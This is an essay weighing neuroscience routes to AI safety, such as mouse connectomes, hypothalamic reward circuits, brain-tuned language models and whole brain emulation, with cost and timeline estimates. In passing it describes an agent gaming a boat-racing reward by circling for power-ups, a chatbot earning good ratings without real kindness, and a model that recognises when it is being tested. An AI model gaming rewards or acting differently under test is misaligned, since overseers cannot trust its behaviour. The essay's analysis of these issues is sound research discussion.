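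E11 Bio (2025) released the full details of PRISM that October, along with a pilot study in part of a mouse's hippocampus. E11 Bio reported that barcodes made tracing more accurate and helped bridge gaps. But the pilot expanded the tissue only about fivefold. Each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) covered about 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres, according to the dataset's description, E11 Bio's *E11bio PRISM*. LICONN's voxels were about 10 × 10 × 26 nanometres, roughly one-fortieth the volume. A cheap mouse connectome probably needs both barcodes and LICONN's resolution in the same tissue, and Payne plans to combine them.

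In December 2024 Payne predicted that a mouse connectome could be ready within five years, with E11 Bio increasing both the volume of tissue and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year. Five tenfold increases multiply the volume by 100,000, so E11 Bio would need to start from about 0.005 cubic millimetres. Payne had promised the detailed methods, the first milestone, for early 2025, but they came late.

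Payne also explains where the savings should come from, which makes it possible to check the $30 million figure against Wellcome's:

| Item | With electron microscopes | Saving Payne expects | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10-fold | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | nearly all | close to zero |

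The total is between $28 million and $110 million, even if proofreading costs nothing. Mapping a mouse brain for $30 million therefore requires almost everything to go as well as Payne hopes. It also requires software to compress the images as they come in, because Payne estimates that storing one mouse's raw data in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

The upper end is closer to E11 Bio's other forecast, which Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports as $100 million for a first mouse. Payne suggests that later brains might cost tens of millions, or perhaps $10 million, once someone has paid for the development and equipment. The first figure comes from a 2019 blog post by Marblestone. The second comes from a post by Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory helped develop PRISM, and its title includes the condition "if it eliminates proofreading". So all the low estimates come from people who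 are building this technology or have worked closely with them. Zanichelli and colleagues, who are also enthusiastic about connectomics, expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

A sensible optimistic guess is that mapping the first mouse brain will cost about $100 million, though several hundred million wouldn't be surprising. Funders don't have to commit it all at once. They could test whether the cheap method works by spending a few million dollars to barcode and expand one full cubic millimetre of tissue and compare the result with an electron microscope's map of similar tissue.

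### What the map leaves out

Even if brain mapping is funded and succeeds, the resulting wiring diagram can be a poor guide to how signals travel, as the worm experiment has already shown.

Electron microscopes don't show which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels a neuron has, and these help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. The microscopes also tend to miss gap junctions, tiny pores through which electrical signals pass directly from cell to cell. Software can recover some of the missing information. FlyWire's map, for example, includes a predicted main neurotransmitter for most of the fly's neurons.

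Expansion microscopy does better because technicians can stain the same tissue for particular proteins. LICONN distinguished excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and revealed gap junctions. But nobody knows which proteins to stain to predict a synapse's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest finding out by recording from pairs of connected neurons and then staining the receptors in the same neurons. This would be cheap compared with a connectome and would make sense to do before deciding what to label in 70 million cells.

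Neuropeptides are even harder to map. Expansion methods can currently label about 20 proteins, but the mouse brain contains hundreds of peptides. A stain could show that a vole's neuron contains oxytocin, but not when the neuron releases it or how far it drifts.

A connectome also records only one animal's wiring at one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and nobody has measured how much the wiring differs from mouse to mouse. This is a bigger problem for studying memories than motives, since an innate drive ought to have similar wiring in every healthy animal of the same species and sex.

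The fly is a more encouraging precedent than the worm. Researchers have built models of the whole fly brain from its connectome, and these successfully predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. However, these behaviors are much simpler than caring about someone.

The male fly's map is more relevant to social motives. Researchers compared it with the female brain to find out why the sexes behave differently. Just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are absent or take a different form in females, and they cluster in regions involved in decisions rather than sensing or movement. IFP wants to make the same kind of comparison in mice, voles and mole-rats, and the fly result suggests it can narrow the search to a small share of neurons.

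The fly researchers had two advantages, though. They were comparing animals of one species, whose neurons mostly match one to one by type, and they already knew two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, that many of the relevant neurons express. A mouse and a naked mole-rat differ in many ways unrelated to cooperation.

### Mapping is about to overtake recording

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "fundamental asymmetry" between mapping and recording. More microscopes and time will eventually map any brain, but they won't remove the physical limits on recording a living one.

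In mice, mapping still lags behind recording. The largest recording covers 1.4% of the brain's neurons, while the largest detailed map covers 0.2% of its volume. If E11 Bio's forecast comes true, that will reverse within a few years. Neuroscientists would have the wiring of all 70 million neurons and recordings of perhaps a few million, nearly all near the brain's surface.

MICrONS shows how useful it is to have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same tissue. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the team recorded 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips, then mapped the wiring of the same piece of cortex. They could see which neurons were connected and what those neurons had been doing. Nobody can do this at the same scale in a region as deep as the hypothalamus.

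The alternative is to learn how to predict activity from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues would start with worms, flies and larval zebrafish, where researchers can both map and record most of the nervous system, and then apply what they learn to the mouse. The plan is sensible, but it adds a research project of unknown length between the finished map and any conclusions about motives. It also isn't clear that rules learned from larval zebrafish would hold for voles.

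Wellcome's report similarly recommended mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain, taken from animals whose neural activity researchers had already recorded or whose tissue they had labelled with molecular markers. These smaller maps would make the whole-brain map easier to interpret. IFP's milestones don't include any recordings of neural activity.

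## Which questions about the brain could be answered within a decade

Nobody will understand the whole brain by 2036, so a funder with a deadline has to pick a smaller question. For a single question, the earlier tests of timing, usefulness and whether it would happen anyway turn into four conditions:

1. Researchers can settle it without understanding the rest of the brain.
2. The tools they need exist already or soon will.
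3. The answer would change how someone trains an AI.
4. AI companies wouldn't find the answer on their own.

Many questions meet some of these criteria but badly fail another. Explaining how the cortex learns would certainly change AI training, but the problem is enormous, AI companies already have strong reasons to work on it, and solving it could be dangerous. Finding the neurons that make a mouse stop eating is much more manageable, and no AI company will work on it, but the answer wouldn't change how anyone trains a model.

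The best candidate so far is Byrnes's question of how the brain computes the rewards that make people care about each other.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist who taught himself neuroscience, divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that mostly don't. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of a human brain by volume. He thinks the cortex does very little at birth, like a neural network with random weights, and learns vision, language and planning from experience.

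The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it runs on evolved rules encoded in the genome. Byrnes compares them to the "business logic" in a company's software, the mass of code that decides which form to attach for which client. In a *Book review* about the hypothalamus, he writes some of these rules as a program. For example, if an animal is about to starve, its sex drive falls, its pain tolerance rises and eating becomes more rewarding.

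Rewards are the part that matters for AI. The chess program AlphaZero learned all its strategy from a very short reward function, which gives plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. A mammal's reward function is much longer and, if Byrnes is right, includes rules about other animals.

It isn't obvious how a fixed rule could apply to ideas that an animal picks up during its life. Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but evolution can't have wired "admired scientist" into his brainstem.

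Byrnes answers that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as crying or goosebumps. Learning strengthens the connections from neurons that help the prediction and weakens the others. After enough embarrassing moments, just thinking of blundering in front of a colleague makes the predictor forecast the reaction. The steering subsystem can use that forecast to work out the next reward, even if no neuron in the hypothalamus represents "colleague".

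In the conclusion of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes expects the circuits behind social instincts to be "relatively simple input-output functions", so the question of how they work might be small enough to settle. For laughter, his most testable example, he proposes that the hypothalamus contains a group of cells that fires when two inputs arrive together, one linked to bodily arousal and the other to calm. A child being tickled gets both inputs because tickling combines a little danger with a lot of safety.

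Researchers already know which brainstem cells trigger the movements of laughing. Byrnes says in Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* that they could trace which cells send signals to those cells, look for a group with the right two inputs, and stimulate it. These experiments don't require knowing how the cortex understands a joke. His explanation of compassion and spite is further from being tested, he says, because it has more parts and he is less sure of them.

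The question also meets the fourth condition fairly well. Developers have to work out how to make a machine learn before they can build AGI, but they could build it without working out how to make it kind. Byrnes concludes that progress on reward functions has to come from people who pursue it deliberately. This is a bit too strong, since companies already put a lot of work into rewards that make their products helpful and polite. But they seem unlikely to study the hypothalamus to find better ones.

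### Evidence for the division, and doubts about it

The best evidence comes from counting types of cells. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted neurons by gene expression. They found thousands of distinct types, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but most belong to the same few types. For decades neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the greatest variety, because it handles the most sophisticated thinking, and one estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types.

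Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that Byrnes's division explains this pattern. A general learning machine gets better with more copies of the same part, just as a language model gets better with more weights. A set of inborn rules needs a separate part for each rule. They express the difference as a power law, in which the number of cell types in a region grows roughly as *N*^*a*, where *N* is its number of neurons. In learning regions *a* is below 1, so a region with ten times as many neurons has fewer than ten times as many types. In steering regions *a* is above 1. (That can't continue indefinitely, because no region can have more types than neurons, and the exact exponent presumably depends on where anatomists draw the borders.)

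The paper thanks Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so it is not independent support for his theory. The cell counts are better evidence, because the teams behind the atlases were cataloguing cells, not testing his theory. *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (2026), a study of fruit flies, likewise describes the hypothalamus as containing "bespoke" circuits for motivated behaviour, built from complex sets of cell types.

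But the variety of cells doesn't show that they compute rewards, let alone social ones. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to contract dozens of muscles in sequence while checking that the animal isn't breathing in. A brainstem full of such circuits would contain a great many cell types even if all social motives came from elsewhere.

Experiments that switch cells on provide more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which stimulating particular groups of deep neurons produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that helps produce loneliness and the rush of sociability when the animal gets company again. In a few human cases, patients felt despair or shame when doctors electrically stimulated the hypothalamus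 or midbrain, and one report describes extreme generosity. An electrode excites a lot of tissue at once, so we can't tell from these cases which cells were responsible, but they suggest that the deep brain is involved in more than hunger and thirst.

The evidence for Thought Assessors is mostly indirect. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own singing with a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Marblestone takes both findings as signs that brains compute many specialised teaching signals. The findings fit the theory well, but they could also fit other theories of learning.

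One early reader of Byrnes's work predicted that few neuroscientists would accept the argument without objections, and questioned what it means for the cortex to start out "randomly initialized". The division between learning and steering is also imperfect. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that learning regions have some inborn local specialisation, and that the steering subsystem changes with puberty, body fat and social rank. They argue that the steering changes are like updating a few variables in a program, whereas the cortex rewrites itself.

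*Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) offers a different reading of the anatomy. It argues that evolution kept the old brainstem circuits and added new ones on top, and that the cortex affects behaviour by sending signals down to older motor centres. This agrees with Byrnes's view that neuroscientists pay too much attention to the cortex. But the paper treats the deep brain mainly as machinery for carrying out actions, while Byrnes's theory requires it to train the cortex as well, and it may do both.

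Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Mammals' inborn drives probably do sit mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. There is much less support for the claim that compassion comes from a compact circuit that researchers can find and write down, which is the part a funder would be paying to use.

### Thousands of cell groups, at ten a year

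Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand groups of neurons, each with a different function. He thinks researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year, usually when a graduate student in one of a handful of laboratories takes one on.

For example, Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) catalogued the cell types in one small part of the mouse hypothalamus and traced where the cells send their signals. They then silenced one group, which expresses a gene called *Brs3*, and the mice gained weight. It took a large team to learn about this one group's role in making a mouse feel full.

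The table shows how long the work would take at the present rate and at five times that rate. It uses 3,000 for "a few thousand". The middle row uses a count from Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia’s Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity*, which reports that scientists examined 241,096 cells from human hypothalami and found up to 369 subtypes of neuron.

| Groups to characterise | At 10 a year | At 50 a year |
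|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (the whole steering subsystem) | 300 years | 60 years |
| 369 (the human hypothalamus) | 37 years | 7 years |
| 100 (if well chosen) | 10 years | 2 years |

Studying every group is hopeless, but studying a well-chosen hundred within a decade looks possible. The ten groups studied each year are spread over every function of the deep brain, and many concern appetite because obesity research is well funded. If only two in ten concern social behaviour, the well-chosen hundred would take 50 years without new funding.

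More money can speed up this work, because forty laboratories can study forty groups at the same time. But each study takes years, so the two-year estimate in the bottom corner of the table is too optimistic. Studying a hundred groups in five years seems achievable if someone pays for enough laboratories and someone knows which hundred to choose.

Byrnes thinks a wiring map, or connectome, would help most with choosing which groups of cells to study. Researchers could search it for groups with the right inputs and outputs, as in the laughter example, and follow up the most promising ones with experiments. He acknowledges that the map alone wouldn't show which cells produce compassion. He has studied hundreds of papers that trace a few connections at a time, and would happily trade 20 fMRI papers for one of them.

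Byrnes expects a map of the cortex to be much less useful than one of the hypothalamus. The cortex repeats similar circuits, so a small sample already reveals most of the pattern, and scientists already have the MICrONS map and tens of thousands of papers on the cortex. In machine-learning terms, a map of an adult cortex also mainly records trained weights, so it shows what one animal has learned but gives only indirect hints about how it learned. In the hypothalamus, each circuit is different and evolution set most of the wiring, so a map records what he wants to know.

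Even so, the dates are tight. Under IFP's schedule, the labelled reward circuits will be ready at the end of 2029. Ten years of follow-up at the present rate would then end in 2039, while a fivefold effort might finish around 2035. A funder who pays for the map but not for the laboratories that do the follow-up will therefore miss the deadline.

Mapping the hypothalamus first could save time. IFP intends to release a pilot map of about ten cubic millimetres in the first year, so that others can start building tools to analyse it. A mouse's hypothalamus is roughly that size. If the pilot covered it, theorists could start looking for candidate circuits a year or so before the full map was ready. The pilot would lack many of the inputs from elsewhere in the brain, but it would still be a much better start than another piece of cortex.

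### Mice are not people

A mouse that grooms a distressed companion may be doing something quite different from a person who comforts a friend. If so, a funder could pay for a complete explanation of the mouse's behavior and still learn little about human kindness.

Scientists at Columbia University found that human and mouse hypothalami share many cell types, but that the gene networks controlling those cells differ. *Transcriptional conservation and evolutionary divergence of cell types across mammalian hypothalamus development* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared how the region develops in several mammals. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the team identified some genetic features that mammals have kept and others that changed only in humans. The shared cell types are encouraging, but the cells may still connect differently or respond to different things in each species.

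Byrnes takes this objection seriously. He worries that human social drives may differ importantly even from those of chimpanzees, and says he doesn't know whether evolution adjusted existing circuits or built new ones. He once searched the literature for signs that rats and mice feel spite, meaning that they go out of their way to make another animal miserable. He found evidence for compassion but none for spite. Researchers may not have looked properly, but it would be very useful to know whether some species have one without the other.

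IFP responds by proposing to compare species. If prairie voles, mice and naked mole-rats all share a circuit, humans are more likely to have it too. If only the sociable species have it, researchers can look there for the basis of social behavior. Comparing species reduces the risk of mistaking a quirk of mice for a general principle, but it doesn't help with drives that only humans have.

The other reply is that engineers don't need a human drive. Marblestone wants to learn how a fixed set of rules teaches a flexible learner to care about something, and researchers could learn that from a vole as well as from a person. This reply is stronger, but it has the more modest goal of borrowing a technique rather than copying human goodness.

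The obvious solution is to map a human hypothalamus, but that is a much bigger job because its volume is roughly four cubic centimetres, about eight times that of an entire mouse brain. The barcodes that are supposed to make proofreading cheap can't be used on human donors, because they require genetic changes in a living brain. Byrnes himself suggests 2040 for a bare-bones map of a whole human brain, or 2050 or later if money is short.

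### What a lab would do with a finished diagram

Even if an AI lab received a complete diagram of the hypothalamus in 2036, with a note on what each group of cells does, its work would only be starting. IFP calls this kind of atlas a "reference design" for artificial motivation.

Someone would first have to translate the relevant circuits into pseudocode, with rules of the form "if signals A and B are both active, turn on C". Engineers would then need machine substitutes for the signals. Some substitutes are easy to find. For example, the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, has an inborn face detector, and Byrnes points out that a small image classifier from the internet would do the same job. Others, such as a substitute for a hug, are harder to identify.

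The engineers would then put the rules into what Byrnes calls the "slot" for a reward function. Most simple choices, such as "maximise the bank account", are obviously terrible, and he doesn't know of one that is obviously good.

Finally, they would have to train the system and find out what goals it had learned. Byrnes hopes for a science that can reliably predict which goal a given reward function and training environment will produce, but it doesn't exist yet. Humans would be its best source of data, because we know how people turn out in many different environments and by then would also know their innate drives.

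The environment an AI grows up in is also a serious problem. People acquire their values while growing up in a human body, usually in a family, at human speed. Byrnes doubts that any developer would wait ten years for an AI to have a childhood. It could grow up faster among other AIs in a simulation, but then it might become fond of AIs and indifferent to people.

Drives that work well in one environment can also go wrong in a new one. Chen and Macosko point out that human drives evolved in a world without refined sugar or social media, and that we now satisfy them in harmful ways. They compare this to an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. A lab that copied the steering subsystem perfectly would get a reward function with known weaknesses, and would run it in an environment even further than ours from the one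 where it evolved.

The biggest problem is that today's leading AI systems may have no suitable place for a reward modelled on the brain's drives. A language model gets most of its behaviour by imitating text. Byrnes acknowledges that this gives it many human habits automatically, whereas a person copies others only when they want to. Developers do apply a reward later in training, but Chen and Macosko argue that it is far too simple compared with an animal's many competing drives. A richer reward might help, but a rule about craving touch after a week alone has no clear meaning for a chatbot.

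Byrnes predicts that language models will level off before they become AGI and that something more brain-like will replace them. Marblestone accepts that if this prediction is wrong, the theory has little to offer AI safety. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated recent AI progress counts against the prediction, and a funder might reasonably give it a one in five chance of being right.

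If language models level off, AGI will probably come later, so the hypothalamus matters mostly in futures where neuroscientists have more time. Dividing the value of the research by five and then discounting it again for short timelines treats these overlapping risks as independent, which makes the project look worse than it is.

Byrnes isn't sure he needs more neuroscience. After publishing a rough sketch of how human social instincts might work, he told the Future of Life Institute that the sketch might already be enough, with diminishing returns from further detail. He went back to asking directly what reward function an AGI should have, and planned to return to studying the brain only if he got stuck.

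This suggests a cheap test. Researchers could invent several plausible social circuits now, put them into simulated agents that learn by reinforcement, and check whether any become reliably considerate in situations they weren't trained for. If no version works, a more accurate diagram might still help, but someone should be able to explain why it would. If several versions work equally well, the details of the real circuit may not matter much. Either result would be useful to funders before they spend $150 million on maps.

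### Candidates that need less neuroscience

Other proposals use existing tools and apply directly to the kinds of AI that companies already build. Of these, fine-tuning models on brain recordings has the most new experiments. Researchers play stories to people in an fMRI scanner, play the same stories to a speech model, and train the model to predict the scans from its own internal activity. They call the accuracy of these predictions "brain alignment", which is unrelated to an AI's goals.

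In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned two kinds of speech model, each with 90 million parameters, on brain scans from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned models predicted brain activity up to 50% better than the originals. For people whose scans were not used in the tuning, the tuned models needed only about a fifth as much scan data to match the originals' best accuracy. They also did better than the originals on two speech tasks, one of them identifying phonemes.

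However, the researchers had also tuned a speech model on the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model. With enough brain scans, the brain-tuned model matched but did not surpass the Llama-tuned one on the speech tasks, so a developer who only wants the improvement can get it without brain scans.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried the opposite. They trained three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with a billion parameters) to predict brain activity badly while staying equally good at predicting text. The brain scans came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. Control models were trained the same way, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the words.

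On more than 200 language datasets, the models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did worse overall than the controls. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama and weak for GPT-2. The researchers also trained models to predict the brain better, and these beat the controls in every setting. But in some settings they did worse than the original models, which had no extra training and are the comparison that matters for deciding whether to use the method.

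Some evidence suggests that tuned models learn something real about the brain. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning models on fMRI also made them better at predicting recordings from electrodes in contact with the brain, which measure activity on a much faster timescale. That improvement would be unexpected if the models had learned only the quirks of the scanner.

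These experiments tested grammar, meaning and speech sounds, not safety, and used models far smaller than the leading ones. The training scans also came from language and hearing regions of the cortex, which on Byrnes's account hold what people have learned, not what drives them. A better experiment would be to scan people while they decide whether to cheat or help a stranger, tune a model on those scans, and then count how often it cheats or deceives. It would need a control model tuned on another AI's activity, for the reason Moussa and Toneva discovered. This would take a year or two and cost very little compared with a connectome. The experiment will probably find no effect, but it addresses one of the few questions in the field that a funder could have answered by 2029.

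Copying the visual system has a similar record. Image classifiers can make absurd mistakes when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first stage of several classifiers with a fixed model of the primate visual cortex, including the random noise in its neurons. On a mix of deliberate attacks and ordinary corruptions, the hybrids beat the standard classifiers by 18%, but the best existing defences by only 3%.

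This is a real improvement, and it came from one of the best-understood areas of the brain. But companies that sell cameras and cars already want reliable vision, so the work does poorly on the fourth condition. Seeing a picture correctly is also very different from having good intentions.

The last candidate is to transfer methods of analysis between brains and artificial networks. Merlin and Toneva, for example, removed one property from a network while preserving another and looked at what else broke. They suggest using the same procedure to study other properties that emerge during training. A safety researcher might remove whatever lets a model recognise that it is being tested, and see how its behaviour changes.

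So far neuroscience seems to gain more from this exchange than AI safety does. The fivefold reduction in scan data is probably the most useful result in these papers, and it helps brain researchers. Artificial networks are also useful for testing whether a method works at all. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of an old computer chip. They disabled its transistors one by one and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* from running but not other games. The finding was correct but explained almost nothing about how the chip works. Silencing a group of hypothalamic neurons and watching the mice get fat is a rather similar experiment, and Byrnes's plan depends on researchers being able to infer the actual rule from such results.

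## Whether whole brain emulation could arrive in time to matter

The main appeal of whole brain emulation for AI safety is that an accurate enough copy of a kind person should also be kind, even if nobody knows which brain circuits produce kindness.

In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adds that we might find an emulation easier to understand than other kinds of AI, because we have so much practice understanding people. But it is lukewarm overall. A faithful copy would have human failings, and a person's motives might change in a strange digital environment. If emulations are less intelligent than other AI, developers may build the other AI as well, and the world will go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. 80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI looks very risky and the research makes emulation substantially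 more likely to come first. The timing objection therefore applies to emulation too, and emulation is a much bigger project than mapping a vole's brain.

### A scan and a set of rules

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which produces the same behaviour without the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't. Only an emulation is adequate for safety purposes, because a simulation of a kind person, like a chatbot that has learned to earn good ratings, would act kindly without the internal causes of that person's kindness.

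The most detailed attempt to work out whether emulation could help is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong. According to the memo, emulating a brain requires a scan of that particular brain to provide its connectome and the strength of each connection. It also requires a set of rules for how neurons work, which apply more or less to everyone.

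Some of these rules describe how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds or seconds, and scientists have tested the equations for decades. Others describe how the connections change over minutes, days or weeks as the brain learns. Scientists know much less about these because measuring a change requires observing the same synapse at least twice, and the imaging methods detailed enough to show every synapse destroy the tissue.

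An emulation without the learning rules might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form memories. One with slightly wrong rules might be worse. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. djbinder therefore considers it quite possible that uploading a person would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Such a person would be poorly suited to protecting humanity.

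### Worms, flies and mice

The worm's wiring diagram is 40 years old, but nobody has emulated a worm. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, crawls in a realistic zigzag but can't learn. Part of the difficulty is that worms' movement makes their neurons hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons, according to Asimov Press.

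Researchers have had more success with flies. In 2024 a team at UC Berkeley used a crude method to turn the wiring map of a fly's brain into a working model, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* The team gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant, which they found by trial and error. This is one of the models that successfully predicted activity in the fly's feeding circuits. But the team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model couldn't fly, sing or learn.

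In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining how the company had measured it, and acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. He also described future human uploads as "aligned, with your values".

The Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. The foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, which gives its criticism some credibility. It argues that a real test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly.

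In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed that lifelike walking is weak evidence of an accurate brain emulation. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A human emulation could presumably pass for the original person in the same way, with added software compensating for errors in the copied brain.

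Existing mouse models cover only parts of the brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* mentions one with 230,000 neurons from the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the brain. But in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed. It was more a test of the computers than a copy of a brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

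### Schons's dates

Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, gave these estimates in an essay for Asimov Press:

| Brain | Date | Cost | Possible further delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 3–8 years from 2026 | about $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions | 20–50 years |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. Both figures also depend on someone succeeding with a small brain first. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be early 2028, several months before even a wiring map of a mouse brain is due under IFP's schedule.

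AI could speed all this up, but Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data. It would have human motives of some sort, but nobody could choose a trustworthy person to copy.

Schons took up whole brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less sure that it will help, because AI is developing so fast.

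djbinder's claim that the dates for human emulation and AGI have essentially no overlap is a bit too strong. It holds if AGI comes within 20 years, as djbinder expects, and certainly on Halstead's forecast. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as its median for AGI, and an emulation finished in the late 2040s would arrive just before then. That would require Schons's optimistic date to hold, so it isn't safe to count on.

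### If AGI comes first

Emulation might still matter if it arrived soon after AGI. Advanced AI could trace neurons almost for free and design better experiments, but it would have to wait for cells to grow. The memo allows 3–12 months to work out the rules using neurons grown in dishes, which take 1–3 months to mature. It allows 2–4 months to test the method on a mouse and the same again to scan a human brain.

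These steps take between 7 and 20 months if done one after another. The lag could shrink to about six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but it seems more likely to exceed a year, and AI would keep improving during that time.

A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, and scanning one with current electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and $100 billion. LICONN, the light-microscope method, would take even longer at the speed it has reached so far. If someone combined its resolution with the speed of coarser light microscopes, which are 56 times faster, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for about $4 billion. Nobody has combined the two yet, and each extra round of staining to label more proteins would raise the cost proportionally.

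djbinder used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help produce these figures. Claude did rough calculations and some of the writing, and mostly wrote the appendices. At least one number in the appendices is wrong. A cube of tissue one millimetre wide should be 1.6 centimetres wide after 16-fold expansion, but an appendix gives 16 centimetres, which overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. The mistake affects only the estimate of how much laboratory space the project needs, so it doesn't change the conclusions.

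### Twenty thousand chips for one person

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and an emulation has to keep track of all of them. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take 400,000 to a million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. If the emulation updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, memory becomes the main limit. djbinder estimates that storing the state of the synapses takes about 20,000 H100s (range 10,000 to 40,000).

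The practical limit for an emulation on these chips seems to be about five times human speed. All the chips would have to finish each 100 microseconds of brain time before starting on the next, and the calculation takes about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds to do it.

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, so an hour of the emulated person's thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

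All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would support only about 2,000 emulations. This is a serious problem for the most popular plan, which is to make many copies of a few trusted scientists and have them solve alignment quickly. Versions that need less computing power may be possible, for example by training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. But a network trained on a few seconds of behaviour might not preserve how the person's beliefs develop over months, and it might lose the motives that made the person worth copying.

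Of the two other plans, one is to gradually make an emulated person superintelligent, which would work only if everyone else stopped improving ordinary AI in the meantime. The other is to study an emulation as an example of human values. That needs fewer chips, but language models already contain a lot of information about what people value, and researchers can question living people without the fatal brain scan that emulation requires.

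### What $100 million would buy

djbinder sees no role for emulations if AI companies simply carry on. The best case for funding them is a world that recognises the danger, agrees to a global moratorium on further AI development, and uses the time to build emulations. The calculation asks how much a $100 million grant made before AGI would help in that world.

It begins with how much sooner emulations would arrive:

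| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Grant's share | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

A $100 million grant brings emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days, because advanced AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. The time saved barely depends on when AGI arrives, at least over the first ten years, because more time lets the field achieve more but makes the grant a smaller part of the total.

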